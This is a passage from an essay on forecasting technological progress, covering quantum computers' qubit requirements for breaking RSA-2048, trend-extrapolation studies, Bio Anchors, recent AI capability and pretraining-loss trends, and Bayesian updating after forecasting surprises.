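| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3 days | 0.07 million | Cat qubits, almost no bit flips |

Apart from the cat-qubit design, these machines all need between 3 and 10 million qubit-days, so the later ones use fewer qubits largely because they run for longer. This is still progress, because in 2019 even a slower version that took six days needed 16 million qubits.

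Running time matters for forecasts because Mosca and Piani's survey concerns a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Gidney's million-qubit machine would take five days. Its calculation consists of about ten runs of 12 hours each, so five machines working in parallel could finish in about a day, using 4.5 million qubits in total. By the survey's definition, the number of qubits needed on this type of hardware has fallen about fourfold since 2019, compared with a twentyfold drop in the headline figure. One version of Pappalardo and colleagues' design meets the definition easily, with about 611,000 cat qubits and a running time of 1.25 hours.

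Many of these estimates come from companies with a stake in the hardware they assume. Alice & Bob, where most of the cat-qubit team works, builds cat qubits. Google builds flat superconducting chips, so its researchers' skepticism of the longer links is unsurprising. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that nobody has an efficient way to work out its errors from the checks. They think a larger but simpler machine is probably easier to build. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Google's Gidney assumed a grid with no defective qubits.

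Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic, may also be a better target to watch than RSA-2048 because it uses much shorter keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in about 20 minutes, or about nine if the machine did half the work in advance. Such a machine would cause a security crisis without resolving any forecasting question about RSA-2048.

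### When the requirement meets the hardware

Suppose the best machines have 100 good qubits at the end of 2026 and breaking RSA-2048 takes a million. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. Halving the requirement closes the gap by exactly as much as doubling the machine, so the time left is

years = log₂(qubits required ÷ qubits available) ÷ (hardware doublings per year + halvings of the requirement per year).

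The growth rates below are invented, but the starting numbers are roughly right.

| Hardware doubles every | Requirement stays at 1 million | Requirement drops to 100,000 now, then stays | Requirement halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2040 | 2036 | 2035 |
| Two years | 2053 | 2046 | 2040 |

If hardware doubles every two years, a forecast that ignores the falling qubit requirement could be 13 years too late. From 2012 to 2025, the requirement on comparable hardware halved about every 16 months, faster than the rate in the last column. It can't fall forever, and if Gidney is right about conventional hardware, most of the easy savings there are gone. But *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Iceberg Quantum, the company behind the Pinnacle design, now estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 72,000 qubits and 3.7 days. That claim deserves some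 caution because Iceberg published the figures in a website post without a paper, and Heffernan was promoting his own security software.

The calculation also treats all qubits as equally good. The largest atomic machines that have run error-corrected operations used up to about 500 qubits. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, more than half the number the smallest atomic design needs, but nobody has computed with that array. Counting those atoms as working qubits would put the crossing about a year away.

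### What the machines can do

In 2024 Google built one logical qubit from 101 physical qubits and showed that using more physical qubits reduced the logical error rate, as theory predicts when physical error rates are below a certain threshold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that by the end of 2025, several types of hardware had fidelities above 99.9 percent for two-qubit operations.

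Probably the most informative result of 2026 came from Quantinuum, which announced in October that a group of 73 qubits on its Helios machine had an error in only about one of every 200,000 rounds of checks. In *A new record in quantum error correction*, Hughes (2026) reports this as a record. The group stored information but did no calculation. Ivezic (2026) writes in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* that each step up in size cut errors about 12-fold on average, and thinks speed is now the main constraint.

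Gidney's design allows each logical qubit about one error in 10¹⁵ rounds, a rate five billion times lower than Quantinuum's result. If each further step cut errors by a factor of 12, as the first ones did, nine more would be enough, since 12⁹ is about five billion. Quantinuum can't test this yet because Helios has only 98 qubits.

Announcements about the number of logical qubits are harder to interpret. Infleqtion made 30 from 80 atoms in September 2026, but its method can only detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). A machine that must restart after each error can't complete billions of operations. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, December 3, 2026) describes a machine that used 70 error-corrected logical qubits for a task that would take ordinary supercomputers years. That is 5 percent of the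 1,409 that Gidney's design needs, but the reliability of the 70 matters more than their number. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) compares ten studies using four conditions that Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab have proposed for calling a logical qubit scalable.

### A forecast from 2020

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, made one of the few forecasts in this field that extrapolates measured progress. They collected published qubit counts and error rates from 2003 to 2020, kept the record-setting superconducting machines, and assumed that both measures would go on improving exponentially. They then combined the two into an index, the generalized logical qubit, which estimates how many highly reliable qubits a machine could support:

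index = N ÷ [4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) ÷ log(0.01 / p) + 1]²

Here N is the number of physical qubits and p is their error rate. When p is 0.1 percent, the denominator is 63², so the index rises by one for about every 4,000 physical qubits. Sevilla and Riedel equated an index of 1 with basic fault tolerance, the ability to compute reliably despite errors, and an index of 4,100 with breaking RSA-2048.

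| Milestone | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fault tolerance | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

Whether the first forecast was too slow depends on what counts as fault tolerance. Google's 2024 logical qubit worked as a proof of concept two years before the model's 5 percent date, but it stored information without computing. Sevilla and Riedel's index requires an error rate of one in 10¹⁸, far stricter than a first demonstration needs, and a 120-qubit machine with 0.1 percent errors scores only 0.03 on it. By that index, the forecast is still unresolved.

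The RSA forecast has aged worse because the estimated number of qubits needed has fallen, not because of hardware progress. Sevilla and Riedel called their assumptions optimistic and presented the result as a soft upper limit on progress, but they held the requirement fixed. At 0.1 percent errors, an index of 4,100 corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 estimate, and Gidney's 2025 design needs 18 times fewer. Their median path rises from 1 to 4,100 in 20 years, doubling every 20 months, so an 18-fold reduction in the requirement, with their hardware trend unchanged, moves the median about seven years earlier, from 2050 to about 2043. That is still later than the 2035 to 2040 implied by the latest specialist survey.

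The forecasters acknowledged that they had little data. When they used only machines from 2014 onward, the early end of their range moved much closer to the present, and they couldn't tell whether progress had sped up or the data were noisy.

### Aaronson, Kalai and Gidney

Ten years ago Aaronson told people that large-scale quantum computing wasn't imminent, and now he says that it plausibly is. People keep asking why he reversed himself. He likes a friend's comparison of this question to asking why he once said he was 35 and now says he is 45, which suggests that his answer changed because the circumstances did.

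The joke is a fair reply to part of the complaint. Someone who expected a machine in 2032 would have called it 17 years away in 2015 and would call it six years away today, without having changed their mind. But Aaronson says he has also changed his mind somewhat. Hardware progress in 2025 met or exceeded his expectations, and he now takes more seriously the plans of companies such as Google and Quantinuum for 2028 or 2029. He still says he doesn't know how many years it will take, so he is not predicting 2029.

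The mathematician Gil Kalai has long doubted that error correction can work at the scale a useful quantum computer requires. If he is right, such a machine will never be built, even if qubit numbers grow faster. A forecaster who gives his view a 10 percent chance of being right can't give the machine more than a 90 percent chance of arriving by any date. Aaronson says that each new experiment makes him worry less that Kalai is right, and that he now barely worries about it.

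Gidney, who is no skeptic, thinks this moves too fast. In a comment under Aaronson's post, he warned that existing experiments probably couldn't have detected an unexpected problem even if one existed. Google's 2024 logical qubit had an error about once in every thousand rounds. Simpler tests by the same team had revealed a separate problem, attributed to events such as cosmic rays, that caused errors about once in a million rounds. The full logical qubit's ordinary errors would have hidden it almost completely. Google's engineers reduced that problem about ten-thousandfold, but others could appear as the ordinary errors shrink. This is a good reason to distrust the nine further steps Helios would need, because nobody has measured what happens at any of them.

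Gidney also said he will declare victory over the skeptics when logical operations fail about once in 10¹² times, and he gave this a better than 90 percent chance of happening before 2030. Few forecasts in quantum computing are as useful, because this one includes a specific error rate, a probability and a deadline only three years away.

### How much warning there would be

Babbush and colleagues think that tracking the length of the keys quantum computers can break could be a very poor way to judge when encryption is at risk. They think progress comes in jumps as engineers overcome particular obstacles, such as getting error rates below the error-correction threshold or linking separate modules. If a team solves all of those problems before it attacks even a 32-bit elliptic-curve key, it may be able to break a 256-bit key soon afterward. They say that by the time of a public 32-bit demonstration,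 it might already be too late to switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a better test: breaking an obsolete 512-bit system that ordinary computers can already crack. This would use every component of the attack on RSA-2048 but need only 6,656 cat qubits. The full attack needs 3.4 times as many, so if the number of qubits doubled every year, success on the test would give less than two years' warning. The step up could take longer, because breaking RSA-2048 requires each qubit to go a century without a bit flip, compared with two months for the test.

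Secrecy could remove even that warning. Aaronson predicted that researchers would eventually stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real encryption, as physicists stopped publishing about nuclear fission in 1940. A few months later, Babbush and colleagues withheld their elliptic-curve circuits and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. They still announced the total resources the circuits need, but another group might keep a lower total secret, and published estimates would then be higher than the true requirement.

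### Deadlines for replacing the encryption

Google and other organizations have moved up their deadlines for switching to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The U.S. standards agency, NIST, plans to discourage RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Heffernan reports that the federal government's most important systems must switch sooner, replacing the methods that set up secret keys by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031. Replacing the key methods first makes sense because adversaries can copy messages today and could decrypt them later with a quantum computer, but they can't use one to forge signatures until it exists.

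These dates are deadlines, not forecasts. Gidney supports the NIST schedule but doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030. He explained, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." A 10 percent chance of such a computer by 2030 would justify the deadline, so if none exists by then, the deadline won't have been a failed prediction.

The switch to quantum-resistant encryption is also slow. According to Heffernan, about 70 percent of browser traffic to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, already uses it, but only about 15 percent of the website servers behind Cloudflare do.

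### How far this resembles AI

In both fields, better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a forecast based on hardware alone will predict too late a date. Sevilla and Riedel's forecast is a clear example. Both fields also attract heavy investment, and the U.S. Energy Department has a $215 million contest for quantum computing. Savings from better quantum algorithms are unusually easy to measure, because the qubit estimates from 2019 and 2025 are for the same task on the same imagined machine.

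The fields differ more in how useful an unfinished product is. Companies can sell an AI model that is much weaker than next year's, but a quantum computer with half the logical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 can't decrypt even part of a message encrypted with it. Aaronson lists only a few known uses for quantum computers: simulating physics and chemistry, breaking encryption, and eventually some modest gains elsewhere. Until the machines are good enough for those, investors have to fund progress they can't use, and the hardware trend could slow if they lose patience.

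The threshold adds a difficulty that AI benchmarks mostly don't have. Years of improvement in fidelity may produce no working logical qubit, and then a little more improvement makes every added qubit useful. Forecasters who extrapolate from the years before that point will underestimate later progress, but if they extrapolate from the first few steps after it, they may run into the kind of hidden error Gidney described.

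## Extrapolating measured trends, and how often trends jump

A trend line can fit past data very well and still be useless for prediction. Researchers test one by hindcasting, which means fitting the line to only the earlier years of a record, extending it, and measuring how far it misses the later years. Repeating this from every possible starting year can produce thousands of scored forecasts from a few dozen price records. Most of those records cover things that factories already make, so the results apply less directly to a machine or a proof that doesn't exist yet.

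### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and milk. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost changes by about the same percentage every year. Real costs are bumpier than that, so they modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

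log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Each year's change starts from wherever the last shock left the cost, so shocks accumulate and the forecast error grows with the horizon, even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate μ from m past yearly changes, and any mistake in it repeats every year. Over a horizon of τ years, the expected squared error is roughly K² times

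τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in estimating μ. The second is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the data record behind the forecast. In a twenty-year forecast based on five years of data, for example, the main risk is having the wrong slope.

Farmer and Lafond had 37 years of costs for DRAM, a common type of computer memory, with μ = −0.45 and K = 0.38. Over ten years, μ adds up to −4.5, and e⁴·⁵ is about 90, so the median forecast is that memory will be 90 times cheaper. With 36 yearly changes, the typical error is 0.38 × √(10 + 100/36), or about 1.36, on the same logarithmic scale as μ. An 80 percent range extends about 1.3 times that far in each direction, which is a factor of 5.9, so it runs from about 15 to 530 times cheaper.

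| Years ahead | Middle forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times cheaper | Slightly more expensive to 2.6 times cheaper |
| 5 | 9.5 times cheaper | 2.9 to 31 times cheaper |
| 10 | 90 times cheaper | 15 to 530 times cheaper |
| 20 | 8,100 times cheaper | 510 to 129,000 times cheaper |

These ranges are a little too narrow because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Adjusting for how strongly this happens in the DRAM record widens the ten-year range to about 12 to 650.

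The same numbers can give a timeline forecast. Suppose the milestone is memory 90 times cheaper than today's. The chance that the cost is that low reaches 10 percent after about seven years, 50 percent after ten and 90 percent after fifteen. This forecast is fairly useful even though the ten-year cost range spans a factor of 35, because when a technology improves this quickly, a large error in the predicted cost shifts the date by only a few years.

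Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, the shock size K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The forecast error in years depends on the ratio of K to that rate, so it is much the same for fast and moderately fast technologies.

This is the best evidence so far that a forecasting record in one field can help in another. When Farmer and Lafond scaled each technology's errors by its own K, errors from different technologies and horizons fell onto approximately the same distribution. This let them estimate a roughly 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Errors from other technologies helped them set the width of the forecast range, but gave them no reason to move its middle earlier or later. Using errors in AI forecasts to correct the predicted date for a quantum technology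 would require that kind of shift.

The choice of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to drop.

### Experts against trend lines

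An earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), hindcast the costs of 62 technologies with six formulas. Moore's law nearly tied for first place with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. They performed similarly because production tended to grow exponentially, which makes their predictions almost the same. If production suddenly sped up, only Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost.

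According to the summary reproduced in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percent a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer forecast horizons. Farmer and Lafond later found that their random walk did better at short range than the fixed trend lines in the 2013 study.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took expert and model forecasts from various earlier years for six energy technologies, including solar and wind power, and checked them against costs in 2019. The models' 90 percent ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' main fault was giving ranges that were too narrow. Both methods underestimated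 how fast almost all the technologies would improve.

Forecasters have been too pessimistic about some energy technologies but too optimistic about others. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, and in the 2022 tournament both groups expected hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

### How often a trend jumps

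A random walk allows for many ordinary shocks, but some technologies have made decades of progress in one step. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for such cases and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and one invention raised it by 100, the jump counted as 50 years of progress. If the record had been growing exponentially, she did the same calculation with logarithms.

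Across 37 trends, Grace found ten events that were clearly equal to more than a century of earlier progress. The largest was the atomic bomb. Explosives had become only slightly more powerful for their weight over many centuries, but the first nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. Another was the 1987 discovery of a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, that worked at 93 degrees above absolute zero. This was equal to about 140 years of earlier progress. A related material had produced a 26-year jump the year before, so physicists had some warning that the old trend no longer held.

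Some of the 37 trends cover a few decades and others cover millennia, so finding ten huge jumps among them doesn't mean that a technology has a 27 percent chance of one. If the trends averaged a century each, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, there would be one huge jump for every 370 years of a trend, or a chance of about 2.7 percent per decade. The ten events also weren't all separate, since two of them were transatlantic telegraph cables.

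This rate is probably too high for a technology picked without knowing its history, because many trends were on Grace's list because somebody had suggested they might contain a jump. Farmer and Lafond's sample has the opposite problem, since it included only technologies that had improved steadily enough. They found several clear changes of trend, but these were neither large nor frequent enough to spoil the forecasts.

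People who watch many trends will still see jumps fairly often. At 2.7 percent per decade, the chance that at least one of 20 unrelated trends jumps within ten years is 42 percent. So when a benchmark jumps, it matters whether a forecaster had chosen it beforehand or noticed it because it jumped.

### Why Bio Anchors was too slow

Trend forecasts can also fail because the growth rate was wrong from the start. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report was probably the most influential attempt to forecast the arrival of human-level AI by extrapolating trends. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using several biological comparisons, including the processing power of a human brain and all the computation that animal brains had performed over evolutionary history. She then estimated how fast "effective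 compute" (the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) was growing, and calculated when there would be enough to train such an AI. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

The calculation resembles the one for qubits. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(g).

Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, but actual growth from 2020 to 2025 was about 10.7 times a year. At the faster rate, closing a trillionfold gap, roughly the size in question, would take 12 years instead of 22. Her full model was more complicated and gave later dates, but faster growth also brought its dates forward. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it gave 2030.

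Most of the error came from Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200 percent. Correcting only that forecast would cut the 22 years to about 13. Her forecasts of how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper were close.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months through 2019. She expected slower progress on a broader task and adjusted for that. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, and later research found much faster gains on harder tasks. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

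Nobody can score Cotra's 2050s date for human-level AI yet, but her forecasts of the inputs can be graded. They show that a detailed model helps little if one weak estimate determines the answer. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favor. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, had criticized it for treating growth rates as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had given algorithmic progress a wide range, the early dates would have looked much less improbable. Sevilla and Riedel's quantum forecast had a similar flaw in its fixed qubit requirement.

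### The faster trend since 2024

In early 2025, forecasters could see that AI had been improving faster for several months but didn't know whether that would last. Todd says his forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible way to express doubt, but progress continued to follow the faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change by hindcasting. Its researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, predicted the next six months, added one more result and repeated the process. They used four measures:

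- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies hadn't been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

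This evidence is good enough to reject a single steady trend, but it is a much weaker guide to the future. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, including one that reaches infinity on a finite date. None of the eight was an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's data in February and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. That conclusion is hard to defend, because within three months METR's record task length at an 80 percent success rate had doubled.

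The scale of a chart can also create or hide an acceleration. METR's time horizons usually appear on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same space. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of progress while models crossed the first range came from the scale. The scale can't explain fast growth in time horizons of several hours, because tasks in that range do get harder for AI as they get longer.

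Benchmark tasks also differ from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The trend may well be right about benchmarks but a bad guide to when AI can take over a research project.

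Whether AI progress has sped up once or twice is also disputed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had been 1.9 times faster since that month. METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of this, but had no decisive evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation, which is that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and Anthropic's came in late 2025. On this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once, possibly by adopting the same training method at different times, and the leading edge is not moving four times as fast as it used to. Anthropic's gain would then be a one-off change of pace, whereas better AI could cause another speed-up if AI's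 help with research caused this one.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of record. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it wasn't trained on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, and the model's loss is the average over every word or word fragment in the test text.

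According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These steps are small when converted to probabilities, with the three models typically giving the correct next fragment a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

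Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend.

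By Grace's method, nine months of progress at the new rate equaled a little over five years at the old rate. This is a capability jump in the ordinary sense, although it came in several steps and is far smaller than the century-sized jumps on Grace's list.

However, the old rate may be a poor baseline. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat period is as unusual as the steep decline, and the average over both is a better guide. That average is roughly 0.06 a year, based on a fall in loss from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026.

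These readings lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist released the data, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach the middle of that window in

- about five months at the rate since February 2026
- about 15 months at the four-year average
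- about three years at the rate before February 2026.

The data don't yet show which rate will last. Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Newer models also divide text into fragments differently, which alone can change the score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This is some evidence that the change isn't just a quirk of OpenAI's test.

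A bigger problem for forecasters is that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. It doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practice solving problems and are rewarded for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. From 2023 to 2025, loss barely improved while progress on benchmarks sped up. In 2026, loss fell sharply with no matching break in the trend of the capability indexes. METR's researchers suggest that benchmark scores and loss can also improve at different times because models differ in how well they use a long written answer.

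### Smooth progress and pass-or-fail tests

A steady improvement can look like a jump if the test gives no credit for partial success. For example, a model whose error rate per step halves every year could seem to improve suddenly at a proof that needs 50 correct steps in a row.

| Year | Errors per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
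| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 73% |

The second column is a perfectly regular trend. Someone who sees only whole proofs sees almost no successes for a while and then many in quick succession. A straight line through the first few of these results would give a date that is much too late. If the test is a single famous conjecture, there is no curve to extrapolate, because the results are years of failure followed by a proof.

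Researchers have argued over whether all of language models' sudden gains are of this kind. Wei and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It listed many tasks, including arithmetic, on which models did about as well as guessing until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted any of these improvements.

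Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the apparent cases in one large collection of tasks involved two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a close answer. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved gradually with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsh enough rule.

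This explains many jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a particular value, then improved, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Pachocki's account of mathematics at 0.76 fits this pattern, although it covers only one company's models and one kind of achievement.

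The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems, because a smooth measure helps only if someone tracks it beforehand and knows which value corresponds to success. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this for some programming problems, predicting GPT-4's success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI could do this because the smaller models already solved some of the problems some of the time. A model with a 0.5 percent success rate will usually fail all of ten attempts but succeed about five times in a thousand, so repeated trials can reveal progress before an ordinary benchmark does.

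Nobody had a comparable set of small successes from which to predict AI performance in research mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

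## How a surprise should change confidence

A forecaster who has been surprised can move her median date, widen her distribution, or do both. Suppose her median date for a milestone is 2041, and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will arrive between 2036 and 2050. Then a related milestone arrives years early. She could conclude that progress is faster than she thought and move the whole range five years earlier. Or she could decide that she understands the subject less well than she thought, keep 2041 as her median, and stretch the range to 2031 through 2065. Both changes make arrival by 2032 more likely, but moving the range makes a long wait less likely and stretching it does the opposite.

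She can use probability theory to work out how much of each to do if she can say how likely the surprise was under each explanation.

### Weighing a model against a rival

Todd gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by December 2027, and AI apparently solved one in September 2026. Suppose that a forecaster's model of AI progress had given the same 7 percent. She also gave a 20 percent chance to a rival view, that her model was much too slow, and on that view the event had a 50 percent chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the starting probability of each view by the chance it gave to what happened:

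- her model: 0.80 × 0.07 = 0.056
- the rival view: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100

The rival view's new probability is its share of the total, 0.100 ÷ 0.156, or about 64 percent.

A calibrated forecaster should see a 7 percent event about once in fourteen tries, so one such event is weak evidence against her model on its own. She should lose confidence in the model because the rival view made the event about seven times as likely. If the rival view had been less plausible beforehand, or had given the event only a slightly higher probability than her model did, she should change her mind much less.

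| Rival's starting probability | Chance the rival gave the event | Rival's probability afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 15% | 35% |
| 20% | 7% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 27% |

A person who starts with no rival view can't learn anything from this calculation, however bad the miss. The 20 percent is a judgment, and it isn't very useful unless it is made before the event, because afterward almost everyone can think of a model that predicts faster progress.

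The new weights then change her other forecasts. If the next milestone has a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years under her model and a 60 percent chance under the rival view, her overall estimate rises from 20 percent to 42 percent. Her forecast for that milestone still covers a wide range of dates, because she thinks there is a 36 percent chance that the old model, with its much later dates, is right.

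What a forecaster should revise also depends on which explanation of the surprise is right. Todd says he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and that he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If he was wrong about the general pace of AI, he should move most of his AI dates earlier, but if he was wrong only about the gap, he should mainly revise his forecasts for research that depends on new ideas.

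If the deadline had passed without a solution, confidence in the rival view would have dropped only from 20 percent to 12. We usually learn even less from quiet periods, as with the quantum specialists' expired five-year forecasts. Dismissing an early forecast after a few quiet years is therefore an overreaction.

### When the size of a typical error is uncertain

It is a simplification to treat a forecaster as choosing between two ready-made views. More often, she knows neither how biased she is nor how large her errors tend to be, and a single miss is evidence about both.

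It is convenient to measure a miss as x, the natural logarithm of the actual wait divided by the forecast wait. A milestone that was forecast for ten years away and arrives in 3.7 has x = −1. Suppose the forecaster's past experience is worth n earlier milestones, with no overall bias and a typical error of s. In a standard statistical model that treats both quantities as unknown, one new miss changes them to

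new bias = x ÷ (n + 1)

new s² = [n × s² + x² × n ÷ (n + 1)] ÷ (n + 1).

With n = 4 and s = 0.3, her forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.35. The table shows how her forecast for another milestone 20 years away changes.

| What she has just seen | Median wait | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 years | 12 to 33 years |
| A milestone that took 18% less time than forecast | 19 years | 12 to 30 years |
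| A milestone that took 63% less time than forecast | 16 years | 7.5 to 36 years |

The small miss narrows her range because it is about the size she expected and adds a little to her experience. The large miss moves the median four years earlier and raises s from 0.3 to 0.48. The larger s moves the late end of the range from 33 years to 36, even though the surprise was an early arrival. If she had been certain from the start that her typical error was 0.3, the same miss would have moved the whole range earlier without widening it.

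People who rule out late dates after a result comes much earlier than they expected are claiming to know how large their forecasting errors are, even though they have just learned that they didn't.

### The chance that the model itself is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that give a very low probability to some disaster. Their main example was the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An argument can contain a mistake, so the probability people should act on is

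P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is unsound) × P(unsound).

If an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, the one-in-a-billion figure hardly matters, because nearly all the danger comes from cases in which the argument is flawed.
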